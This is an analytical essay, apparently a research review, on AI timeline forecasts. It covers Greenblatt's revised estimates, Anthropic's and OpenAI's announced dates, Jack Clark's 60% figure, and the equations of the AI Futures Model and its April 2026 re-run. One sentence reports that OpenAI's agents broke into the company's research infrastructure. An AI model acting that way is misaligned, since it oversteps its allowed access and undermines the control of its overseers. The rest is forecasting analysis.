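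GPT-5's 80% horizon seemed to tdko to be strong evidence against the superexponential model in *AI 2027*. The superexponential curve on the scenario's website showed an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025, nearly ten times GPT-5's 25 minutes. One of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* replied that the graph was a simplified version of their model, and that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the model's own superexponential runs. One release can indeed show little. GPT-5's 25 minutes is less than one doubling from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15, and the confidence interval for GPT-5 spans three doublings. Over such a short range, a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last looks almost the same as an ordinary exponential.

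Greenblatt also expected a longer gap than Kokotajlo did between AI completing month-long tasks and AI automating research engineering. Both disagreements make Greenblatt's forecast later. With 85-day doublings and a one-year gap, AI would automate research engineering in August 2028, three years earlier than on Greenblatt's central figures.

### Whether GPT-5 counted for too much

A reader of the post asked whether Greenblatt was overreacting to a single model. The reader suggested that OpenAI might have wanted to match its competitors with the smallest model it could serve, in which case GPT-5 was never meant to show how far AI had come. Greenblatt replied in the comments at Redwood Research that most of his revision did not come from GPT-5, and that its release had only prompted him to write up the year's changes.

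His July post supports this, since it already listed the disappointments of the spring: Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 had fallen somewhat short of the fast view's predictions, bigger pretraining runs had not produced much better models, and OpenAI had released nothing much better at software than o3. Greenblatt also forecast GPT-5's horizon in that post. He took o3's horizon of an hour and a half, doubled it to account for four months of progress on the faster recent trend, and rounded down to 2.75 hours. GPT-5's actual horizon was half an hour shorter, which is well within the noise.

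GPT-5's result was so close to the forecast that it gave little reason for a change of mind. It did rule out a jump to more than 6 hours, which Greenblatt had called plausible but unlikely. In July he had also worried that he was still working from old beliefs, and had picked the weeks after the release as a good time to reconsider. Much of the August revision was therefore a late response to evidence from earlier in the year.

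The reader's objection weakens Greenblatt's inference about pretraining more. He believed that GPT-5 was probably not built on a substantially better pretrained model, and took this as some evidence that OpenAI expected weak returns from making one. If OpenAI was mainly trying to keep the model cheap to run, the lack of a better pretrained model is little evidence of what a larger model could do. A commenter in tdko's thread guessed from GPT-5's cost and speed that it was about the size of the older GPT-4.1, and so did not expect it to be the biggest release of the year.

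METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated past models on 228 tasks instead of 170, raising GPT-5's 50% horizon from 138 minutes to 214 and o3's from 94 to 121. On the new figures, GPT-5 beat Greenblatt's forecast, and the doubling time between the two models fell from about 200 days to about 137. The apparent return to the old pace after o3 depended heavily on which tasks METR had chosen. Greenblatt could not have known the new figures in August, although he had warned in July that METR's tasks might understate longer horizons. The next few months did not immediately contradict his longer timelines either. METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025, at 2 hours 42 minutes and judged it to be on trend.

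Results from Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2, and then from Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, contradicted Greenblatt's assumption of 170-day doublings. In the April 2026 post for Redwood Research that explained his return to shorter timelines, he put the doubling time for 2025 at about three and a half months. The results were also evidence against his assumption that superexponential growth would come late, at least on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check.

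## Dates set by AI companies

Anthropic gave an earlier date than any of the *AI 2027* forecasters. In March 2025, in recommendations for the US government's AI action plan, it wrote that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Such a system would match or beat Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and use every digital interface a human worker uses. It would reason through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. Anthropic cited its newly released Claude 3.7 Sonnet as evidence.

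Anthropic's documents differ in how firmly they state this view. Greenblatt compared them in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* in November 2025. The web page with "we expect" credits the view to "Machines of Loving Grace", a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei had written only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. In the document it sent to the government, Anthropic wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but also that someone would build them during the current administration. Greenblatt thought the second statement implied perhaps an 80% chance of such systems by January 2029. He considered 50% a fair reading of the chance Anthropic gave for early 2027, though some of the wording would fit 25%.

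### A timeline that could fail early

Greenblatt then took the claim to mean that powerful AI could take over all or nearly all AI research and development, the remote scientific work of most labs and companies, and the vast majority of remote office jobs. If AI obviously cannot do these things by the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed. He expected AI research to be the easiest of the three to judge, at least for people inside AI companies.

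Greenblatt wanted to test Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI in March 2027 before 2027 arrived. If Anthropic expected fairly smooth progress, a series of lesser results would have to come first. He took their order from *AI 2027*, a scenario that reaches a similar level of capability in September 2027. He judged that the world of October 2025 was about where the scenario had been in June 2025, 27 months before it reaches that level. Only 17 months remained until March 2027, so he shortened the scenario's intervals to about 60% of their length.

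| Date | Speedup of research engineers | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3x | Starting point |
| March 2026 | 1.8x | Usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3x | Usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | 5x | Usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | – | Does all or nearly all research engineering |
| February 2027 | – | Does all or nearly all AI research and development |
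| March 2027 | – | Powerful AI |

Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, mainly because the table's timeline is much faster than the trends suggest. METR's trend pointed to a 50% time horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026. Greenblatt guessed that horizons on real engineering work inside a company were about half as long, or one 8-hour working day.

He considered several ways progress might beat the trend. AI could speed up its own development, but he estimated that making engineers ten times as fast might make overall progress only about 70% faster. Superexponential growth could beat the trend only if it set in almost completely within the next two doublings. Breakthroughs big enough to break the trend seemed to happen about once a decade. He was more sympathetic to the simpler argument that AI could barely do software engineering on its own eighteen months earlier,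 so it might be able to do all of it in another eighteen. The time-horizon trend had too short a history to rule this out. Partly for that reason, he gave a 15% chance that AI would make engineers more than ten times as fast by the end of 2026. Even if AI fully automated engineering by then, he thought powerful AI might still be one to four years away.

He expected that in early 2027 AI would speed up research engineering about 2x and complete day-long engineering tasks more often than not. He also expected AI companies' revenue to reach about $100 billion a year by May 2027. On this view, December 2026 would look like March 2026 in the table.

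### What 2026 has shown

The speedup came sooner than Greenblatt expected. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, adds that the true figure was probably somewhat lower, because developers tend to overestimate such gains. But even half that figure would match the 2x speedup that Greenblatt had not expected until a year later. In November ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing its AI twice as quickly as the year before. If AI is the cause, Greenblatt's arithmetic implies that it is either making engineers more than ten times as fast or speeding up much besides engineering.

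AI also appears to have reached day-long tasks early. METR estimated that Mythos Preview, a model from April, had a 50% horizon of "at least" 16 hours, the most METR's tasks could measure. Greenblatt's trend put that level in December. Halving the horizon, as he did, gives eight hours, or one working day. It is less clear how often AI finishes such work unaided. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours in the six months before September needed at least one human intervention. At Anthropic, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May. That rate counts only sessions that needed no correction, as graded by another copy of Claude.

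Revenue is ahead too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, a rate of $67 billion a year, so the industry as a whole has very probably passed $100 billion.

Anthropic's date requires much more progress than this. The table has AI usually completing two-week tasks by June 2026, but that same month Anthropic wrote that tasks taking days "could come into range this year" and tasks taking weeks in 2027, so its own extrapolation was already slower than its prediction required. If the horizon doubled every four months from 16 hours in April, it would reach 64 hours in December. Greenblatt's halving reduces that to 32 hours, or about four working days, while the table has AI doing nearly all research engineering by then. Progress was faster than expected on huge software projects that are easy to check, such as rewriting the Rust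 compiler. In the written description of his timeline, Greenblatt had AI usually completing these in perhaps October or November 2026, but by April he reported that AI could often do tasks of that kind.

AI has moved faster than Greenblatt expected but more slowly than Anthropic's date requires. The date has not formally failed, since it is still seven months away. Greenblatt had written that he would raise his estimate of the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 to about 15% if the June row came true, with engineers working three times as fast and AI usually finishing multi-week tasks. Engineers may have reached that speed by June, but AI was not usually finishing multi-week tasks.

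In March 2025 Amodei made a prediction with an earlier deadline, that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve. Greenblatt judged that AI had not reached 90% on time. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, by a count the company calls conservative. The predicted date was too early, though not wildly wrong. The result is a poor guide to the larger prediction, because the share of code that AI writes is weak evidence of how much faster the work goes.

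### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced its dates as goals. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post reproduced in *Bluesky Thread* (2025) that the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, but that "we may totally fail at this goal." On a livestream the day before, he had called both dates "plausible", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said on the same livestream that the company might be quite wrong about the dates but was planning around them. A reporter for The Information nevertheless called the dates a "very specific prediction".

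On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Altman's post had not defined it, so nobody outside OpenAI could have said in advance what would count as missing the goal.

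The evidence is mostly about how much researchers use the agents. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was getting 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. In May, agents still ran for less total time than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the 3.1 measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI reports that success rates rose between January and July, but the longest tasks its text gives a figure for are four to eight hours long, and people usually had to step in on those. The claim about tasks of a few days is therefore hard to check. The announcement is still informative, because "intern" roughly suggests a system that does bounded tasks while people steer.

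The 2028 goal is harder to compare with the forecasts because it refers to a different milestone. OpenAI now describes it as a researcher that "can work under human supervision", and reports strong progress toward it. Greenblatt's milestone is full automation of AI research, when people would have almost nothing to contribute. OpenAI could announce an automated researcher in March 2028 while its staff still choose what to work on. They do so now, and high-level planning remains a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents write. A forecaster who expects full automation in 2031 could therefore also expect OpenAI to meet its goal.

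### Clark's 60%

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated in his newsletter (*Import AI 455*; Clark, 2026) a chance of about 60% that by the end of 2028 a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without human help. He gave 30% for 2027 and did not expect it in 2026. If it has not happened by the end of 2027, these figures imply a chance of about 43% (30/70) for 2028.

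Clark cited public benchmarks as evidence. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce a published paper's results from its code, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small language model. The average speedup rose from 2.9x in May 2025 to 52x in April 2026, while a person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. AI did worse on PostTrainBench, which asks it to fine-tune small models to do better on other tests. The best systems scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions that human researchers had tuned.

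From this, Clark concluded that AI can already automate much of AI engineering, perhaps all of it. Whether it can automate research depends on how much research needs new ideas, and Clark thinks it needs few. Ideas like the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and in between people scale a system up, see what breaks and fix it. He believes even uncreative AI could advance the field this way, though more slowly. Yet he also gives the need for creativity as his reason for not expecting the milestone in 2027, so the date depends on the part of his argument he has the least data for.

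For a test in Anthropic's June report, researchers took 129 moments from real work sessions at which a person had gone off course, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the person's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. At 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. AI seems to be getting better at noticing when work has gone off course, but it remains well behind a researcher who is choosing well.

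Clark's 60% is more than twice the 26% that Greenblatt gave in April for full automation by the same date, but part of the gap exists because they forecast different milestones. A model could train a successor by following a known recipe and still be much slower than the company's staff at improving that recipe. Clark also wrote that missing the date would reveal "some fundamental deficiency" in current methods. His argument doesn't fully support that claim, since a shortage of chips or electricity could also delay the milestone into 2029. Anthropic's June report lists both as possible limits.

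In September 2025 Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed that the company still expected powerful AI around early 2027. His May 2026 estimates make that unlikely on Greenblatt's reading, in which powerful AI includes the automation of AI research. Clark gave that automation a 30% chance by the end of 2027, so he must give powerful AI less than a 30% chance by the middle of that year.

### What the companies want and what they know

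Anthropic's later statements are vaguer. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be one to two years away or "considerably further out", which moved his earliest date from 2026 to 2027. Notes on an interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, record a range of one to three years and 90% confidence by 2035, which would fit a median of 2027 or 2031. The June report, which Clark co-wrote a month after publishing his 60%, gives "20XX?" as the date when AI builds its own successors. In early November, Anthropic stated in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold is overall progress at twice the company's fastest earlier sustained rate, plausibly because of AI. Anthropic's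 claim is about the present pace and gives no date for powerful AI. Tao Lin, who works on safety at Anthropic, was more specific. He said in November that AI would match or beat top experts in almost every field by the end of 2027, according to IT之家's *Anthropic研究员预测2027年底AI在几乎所有领域超越顶尖专家* (2026).

A near date has been useful to Anthropic for quite different purposes. In its March 2025 recommendations, the company used one to support requests for tighter chip export controls and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. Anthropic (2026) filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October, and Mowshowitz reads self-improving AI as the core of the business plan in that filing. A near date also supports the slowdown that Amodei (2026) called for in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Given these uses, the company's public dates would probably be much the same even if its private estimate were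 a few years later, though this does not make the dates wrong.

AI companies use models before release and can watch their own researchers work. In March 2026, for example, outsiders could not see the fourfold output that Anthropic's staff were reporting. This access gives companies an advantage over outsiders in judging how fast research is going now. It helps less in predicting how long the remaining steps will take, because no company has yet automated research taste and measured how long that took. Clark had access to all of Anthropic's data but based his estimate primarily on public information.

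Companies also partly control the dates they announce. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks this summer after its agents broke into its research infrastructure. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on better ones. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Delays this short hardly affect a forecast for 2028, but six weeks is a large part of the time left before July 2027.

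## The AI Futures Model of December 2025 and its first re-run

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the forecasting model behind *AI 2027* with the AI Futures Model, a simulation that anyone can run on the project's website with their own settings. The old forecast used one model for the years before the Superhuman Coder (SC) and another for the years after it. The new model uses the same equations for the whole path, which the AI Futures Project divides into three stages. The first stage, in which AI takes over coding, ends with the Automated Coder (AC). The second, in which AI acquires research taste, ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

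### How compute and labor become progress

The simulation takes two forecasts as given: how much computing power the leading company will have, and how large its staff will be. The company splits its compute in fixed proportions between training models, running experiments and running AI coders. Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's time-horizon paper, summarized the equations in the forum discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). How capable AI is depends on effective compute, *E*, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, *S*. Efficiency grows with research effort, which is research taste, *T*, multiplied by experiment throughput, *X*:

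$$E = C_{\text{train}}\times S,\qquad \frac{dS}{dt} = S^{\,1-\beta}\times T\times X$$

The exponent *β* measures how much harder new gains become as software improves. Dividing the second equation by *S* gives a growth rate of *T* × *X* / *S*^*β*. Lifland's median for *β* is 0.315, so with constant research effort the growth rate halves each time efficiency rises tenfold.

Throughput depends on both experiment compute and coding labor:

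$$X = \big(a\,K^{\rho} + (1-a)\,N^{\rho}\big)^{1/\rho},\qquad K = (\text{experiment compute})^{0.65},\qquad N = (\text{coding labor})^{0.5}$$

The 0.5 means that a hundred times as much coding labor counts for only ten times as much, because labor added in parallel brings diminishing returns. The weight *a* sets how much compute matters relative to labor. The median for *ρ* is slightly below zero, at −0.155, so neither input can fully replace the other. Even with unlimited coders, experiment compute limits how fast research can go. The authors are very unsure what that maximum pace is, and their 90% interval for it runs from 2 to 201.

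In the model, coding consists of many tasks, and AI can do each one once effective compute passes that task's threshold. People then move to the remaining tasks. If AI does half of the tasks almost instantly, the default settings give the company the equivalent of 2.8 times as much coding labor, or 1.7 times as much after diminishing returns. Research as a whole speeds up by less. With Lifland's settings, the AI of late 2025 sped up software research by a factor of only 1.1.

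### How a time horizon dates the Automated Coder

These equations give the effective compute on each date, but not how much an AC needs. The project estimates that requirement from METR's time horizons. It first runs the simulation without any help from AI, which converts METR's trend over time into a trend over effective compute. The forecaster then extends the trend to the 80% time horizon that an AC would need, and the effective compute at that point is the requirement. In December, Kokotajlo's median for the time horizon was three years of human work and Lifland's was 125 years.

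The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve. The project fits this curve so that it reaches 100% at the required level of effective compute and matches the forecaster's estimate of how much AI already helps engineers. In the final run, AI does contribute to research, and the AC arrives when effective compute reaches the required level.

The trend has the same superexponential form as in the *AI 2027* supplement, but it now applies to effective compute instead of months. Each doubling of the horizon takes *d* times as much growth in effective compute as the one before, with a median *d* of 0.92. The table shows roughly how this affects the dates if the 80% horizon starts at half an hour, the first doubling takes 5.5 months (both authors' median) and effective compute keeps growing at a steady rate.

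| Required 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Constant difficulty (*d* = 1) | Each doubling 8% easier (*d* = 0.92) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years (Kokotajlo) | 13.6 | 75 months | 47 months |
| 125 years (Lifland) | 18.9 | 104 months | 55 months |

Counted from the end of 2025, the times in the last column lead to November 2029 and July 2030. The full model gave late 2029 with Kokotajlo's settings and late 2030 with Lifland's, so the simple sum is close to the full model's results.

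The simple sum is much less accurate when *d* is near 1. With constant difficulty, Kokotajlo's settings gave 2034, about two years later than in the table. When one of the authors raised *d* to 0.99 in Lifland's version, the AC arrived in January 2040, while the simple sum would put it in late 2033. This is mainly because the project expects the leading company's compute and staff to grow more slowly in later years. A delay pushes the remaining doublings into those years, which delays them further. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa complained that this one setting could move the AC from 2028 to 2049.

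No measurement yet determines *d*. The case for a value below 1 still rests mostly on the argument that an AI better than people at tasks of every length must have an infinite time horizon. A physicist objected in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement that an engineer does perhaps ten years of actual software engineering in a career, so an AI that is reliable on ten-year tasks would already be superhuman. Its horizon could keep rising steadily to 100 and 1,000 years without ever becoming infinite, much as chess programs kept improving after they passed the best players.

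Kokotajlo replied by describing a graph of work quality against time spent, with one line for a person and one for an AI. At present the AI's line starts higher but rises more slowly, and the time horizon is the point where the person overtakes it. If the AI comes to gain as much from extra time as the person does, the lines never cross and the horizon is infinite, although the AI itself is finite. This shows that an infinite horizon makes sense, but not how soon the trend will start to bend toward one.

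Kokotajlo also accepted that someone could reasonably assume exponential growth and a lower requirement for a superhuman coder. The physicist had suggested that an 80% horizon of one month might be enough. Growing from half an hour to one month takes 8.4 doublings, or 46 months at a constant 5.5 months each. The superexponential curve takes almost the same time to reach Kokotajlo's requirement of three years of work. A forecaster therefore has to choose the curve and the requirement together.

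Another forum commenter argued that the project's choice might be inconsistent. If METR's horizon rises superexponentially only because of how METR measures tasks, then AI reaches any given horizon sooner without being any better at research. The forecaster should then raise the horizon required for an AC instead of moving the date earlier. One of the authors replied that a very high horizon is direct evidence of an AC. It is, but the strength of that evidence depends on why the horizon is high. The objection seems to work against the argument from infinite horizons. It is weaker against Lifland's other argument, that planning and error correction carry over from long projects to longer ones, because an AI with those skills really is more capable.

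Critics also thought the requirements were far too high. One called both three years and 125 years "complete overkill" for automating enough coding to make experiments and research taste the bottleneck. Kokotajlo agreed about the 125 years, and said this was a large part of why he had chosen a lower figure. Another commenter defended a high requirement as an allowance for the tacit knowledge that real jobs need. A reader pointed out that METR tested models with only basic software tools around them, so a company with better tools might need a shorter horizon. The reply was that METR had since tried other tools and grown more confident in its setup, but lowering the requirement a little would be reasonable. On the superexponential curve, cutting the requirement from 125 years to three brings the forecast in the table forward by only eight months.

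There was also a dispute about whether to plot the horizon against effective compute. One commenter argued that a straight line over calendar time would have predicted progress in computer chips better than a line over investment. Another cited a comparison of 62 technologies by Nagy and colleagues, in which cumulative production predicted costs slightly better than time did. Kokotajlo's side is easier to defend for dates in the 2030s. If a collapse in investment would break the trend, a moderate slowdown in investment should also slow progress to some degree.

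### Research taste and the speed of the later stages

In the model, taste is 1 for the median researcher and 3.7 for a researcher in the top 0.1%, who is 3.1 standard deviations above the median. An AI's taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations with each tenfold increase in effective compute. The company's overall taste is an average over its researchers, and AI replaces those whose taste is worse than its own. The average rises slowly while AI replaces only the weakest researchers, and faster once everyone relies on the AI's judgment.

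Better taste gets more out of each experiment, which produces better AI with better taste. Whether this loop speeds up by itself depends on how taste responds to effective compute. If taste grows as the power *m* of effective compute, and compute stays fixed, then each doubling of taste takes

$$2^{\,\beta/m\,-\,1}$$

times as long as the one before. Lifland's median settings have *m* at 0.248 and *β* at 0.315, which gives 1.2. Each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so taste alone would not cause a runaway acceleration. In the *AI 2027* model the corresponding figure was about 0.7. The new model still had successive doublings getting faster in 38% of simulations, and 17% were at least as aggressive as *AI 2027*.

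Growth in compute can get AI to superintelligence (ASI) even when the loop slows down. With Lifland's settings, the median simulation took five years to go from the AC to ASI. Lifland's own median estimate for this interval was two years, and Kokotajlo's was one and a half. In the model, the interval is usually longer when the AC comes later, because compute is growing more slowly by then. Kokotajlo was unsure about this, and thought a late AC might lead to an extremely fast takeoff because so much compute would have accumulated by then.

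There is little evidence for the formula for research taste. It implies that an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would choose research ideas 50 times as well, and Kwa doubted whether anyone could know that. The authors had a survey of 12 people that roughly supported the formula within the human range, but they advised treating it with great caution.

A commenter on the project's site raised a deeper objection, arguing that researchers learn taste by watching experiments and that what they learn goes out of date as the field moves on. An AI's taste should therefore depend on how many experiments the company runs and how much the AI learns from each. An author replied that adding this to the model would probably not change the results much. The commenter answered that the whole model is, to a first approximation, about exploding research taste, which makes the assumption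 hard to treat as a detail. The criticism affects the time from the AC to superintelligence much more than the AC's arrival date.

### Why the dates moved three to five years later

To compare the two models, the project used both to forecast the arrival of the SC, with each of Lifland's settings at its median. The old time-horizon model gave January 2027 with superexponential growth and September 2028 with exponential growth. The new model gave December 2031. The project broke down the gap of about five years between the superexponential forecast and the new one as follows.

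| Change | Effect on the SC date |
|---|---|
| Less speedup from AI before the SC | about 2 years later |
| New settings, mostly for how the time horizon grows | about 1 year later |
| Slower growth in the company's compute and staff | about 1 year later |
| Experiment compute added as an input | about 1 year later |

The first row covers two differences between the models. In the old model, AI that doubled the pace of research would have permanently doubled the growth rate of software efficiency. The authors had not noticed this assumption. With the new equation and *β* at 0.315, a permanent doubling of research effort eventually leaves software about nine times as efficient as it would have been (2 to the power 1/*β*), but growth then falls back to its earlier rate. The old model also gave much larger speedups from AI only partway to an SC. About half of that excess came from the interpolation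 bug titotal had found, and the rest from a more optimistic choice of method.

The corrections of spring and summer 2025 had already accounted for some of the five-year difference. After them, the old time-horizon model had a median of November 2029 for the SC, and the new model's median was between two and three years later. The AI Futures Project said that better modeling had changed its views more than new evidence about AI had. The later date mostly reflected errors in the old model, and only to a small extent slow AI progress. The size of the early speedup was still a judgment, because nobody had good data on it yet.

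### What the authors believed

Lifland and Kokotajlo used the model's output differently. These were their forecasts in December and January:

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder, model output | late 2029 | late 2030 |
| Automated Coder, own median | late 2029 | mid-2032 |
| TED-AI, own median | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland again moved the AC date later, this time by about a year and a half, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes. He thought a similar adjustment in April 2025 had improved that forecast. He also expected shortages of training data, which the model leaves out, to slow progress. He put TED-AI a year and a half earlier than the model did, because the model does not include AI speeding up chip design, chip production or the wider economy. His forecast therefore had the later milestones following the AC much more quickly than the model's did.

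Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened the range around it. He gave a 9% chance that AI would take off by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. He felt that the AC could not be more than five years away, but wrote that he was "mostly just going with what the model says". He also had private information that pointed to earlier dates, and said he expected to move his forecast earlier once he had looked into it. A reader complained that a forecaster who did not trust his own judgment could hardly expect others to trust it. The complaint is a little unfair, because the equations let readers see where a forecaster's intuition differs from the model's result. But Kokotajlo had chosen many of the model's settings himself, so its output was not an independent check on his judgment.

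In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a clarification of how far the forecasts had moved. Several newspapers had confused the old mode with the new model's date. They had also mistaken the website's default date, which came from Lifland's settings, for Kokotajlo's view. The project says it wrote to each publication and that the only one to reply denied any error. The project made Kokotajlo's settings the default.

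The AI Futures Project's record of past medians lets readers separate the model's revision from the forecasters' changes of mind. Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2029 in August, after he had talked with Greenblatt and broadly agreed with his longer timelines. In November it was 2030, and in January 2026 it was December 2030. More than half of his change came before the new model was finished. Lifland's median went from 2031 in April to 2033 in July, after the corrections to the old model and evidence that AI tools were slowing programmers down. He moved it to 2035 in November because of early results from the new model, and kept it there.

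Over nine months, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half, while the model's date for the SC moved by five years. The authors had never fully believed the old model's early dates. The project changed its main coding milestone from the SC to the less demanding AC, so comparing an old SC date with a new AC date makes the revision look smaller than it was.

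### Kwa's simpler alternative

Kwa's other complaint was that the model has 33 parameters. More detail can make a model more accurate, but it also makes mistakes harder to find and gives the forecaster more numbers to guess. In February 2026 he spent about 15 hours building an alternative with eight parameters and no time horizons:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\,\zeta}\, S^{\,1-\beta}$$

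Here *L* is human labor, *C* is compute, and *f* is the share of AI research and development that AI can do. People work only on the remaining share, so their labor counts double when AI does half of the work and a hundredfold when it does 99%. The share *f* follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute, approaching 100% but never reaching it.

Kwa guessed that AI could already do 25% to 50% of the work in January 2026. He assumed that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. In the middle of his range, a 17-fold gain in effective compute raises automation from 50% to 73%. At that pace, automation would rise from 37.5%, the midpoint of his guess for January 2026, to 99% in a little under six years. The full simulation, in which compute growth slows and software gains become harder, gave a median date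 of mid-to-late 2032 for 99% automation.

The result is useful because it doesn't depend on superexponential growth. Kwa concluded that the AI Futures Model's findings still hold after a good deal of simplification, and that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. His evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. His future compute figures roughly follow the AI Futures Model's, and he got his other inputs from existing models and from asking around, so the two models share many guesses. His date also depends heavily on how much extra compute each further step of automation takes, which nobody had measured. According to METR's note, he did not put much weight on the exact date, and testing the model on earlier years was probably impossible because AI had automated so little before 2025.

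People on both sides supported basing forecasts on how much AI speeds up work. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he would rather extrapolate coding uplift than time horizons if good data existed, and in August 2026 the project added coding speedup and revenue as anchors.

### The re-run of April 2026

Three months after releasing the model, the project ran it again with new inputs. Kokotajlo's median for the AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q1 2026 timelines update* reports that Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, although his December forecast was mid-2032. Both moved their TED-AI forecasts about a year and a half earlier, to around mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and mid-2033 for Lifland.

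The update gives four main causes. METR had re-estimated its time horizons with a larger set of tasks, which made the recent trend steeper. The project added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his median estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an AC would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

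The effect of the last cause is the easiest to calculate on its own. Cutting the requirement from three years to one removes log₂(3), or about 1.6, doublings, which saves a little over six months if each doubling takes four months. The same change saves less time in the full model because the doublings between one year and three years come last, when each takes much less time than the first. If the doublings start from half an hour and each takes 8% less time than the one before, those last 1.6 doublings take about 2.3 months in total.

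Other parts of the model also affect how much time a lower requirement saves. Lowering the requirement moves the point at which AI can do all coding, so partial automation comes sooner and speeds up research earlier. But AI is already speeding up research considerably by the last doublings, so removing them saves less time. Slower growth in compute increases the saving, because those doublings would have taken longer.

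The shorter doubling time changes Kokotajlo's date far more than the lower requirement does. The same simple calculation, with a starting point that excludes the new task set and the new models, gives the following changes.

| Settings | Time from the end of 2025 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| December: 5.5 months, three-year requirement | 46.5 months | November 2029 |
| Doubling time cut to 4 months | 33.9 months | October 2028 |
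| Requirement also cut to one year | 31.6 months | August 2028 |

The sum comes close to his published revision, with more than a year from the doubling time and only about two months from the requirement. This is partly luck, because the sum leaves out AI's own contribution to research and the slowdown in compute growth. For Lifland, cutting the doubling time from 5.5 to 4.5 months accounts for about ten months, roughly half of his revision. The rest has to come from the new data, finishing more of the doublings before compute growth slows, and his own adjustments.

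Three of the four causes go back to METR's time horizons, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. In December, Kokotajlo had thought that the faster time-horizon trend since 2024 probably came from companies scaling up reinforcement learning faster than they could sustain, and that a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. A forum commenter had made a similar argument, and Lifland had replied that his 5.5-month doubling time already allowed for a slowdown. When the next models stayed on the fast trend, both men gave up most of that allowance. Three months of data could not rule out a later slowdown, but Kokotajlo had written in advance that he would watch this trend and move his forecast earlier if it continued at the same pace.

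His lower requirement is harder to check, because the update gives no measurement that supports requiring one year of work instead of three. The project also cited evidence from outside the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. Some AI company researchers the authors respected still predicted automated research within a few years, but the authors gave this little weight because many other researchers expected it later. The authors also compared events with the *AI 2027* scenario and found that the AC would arrive in 2028 if events continued at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

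## Grading the AI 2027 scenario against events

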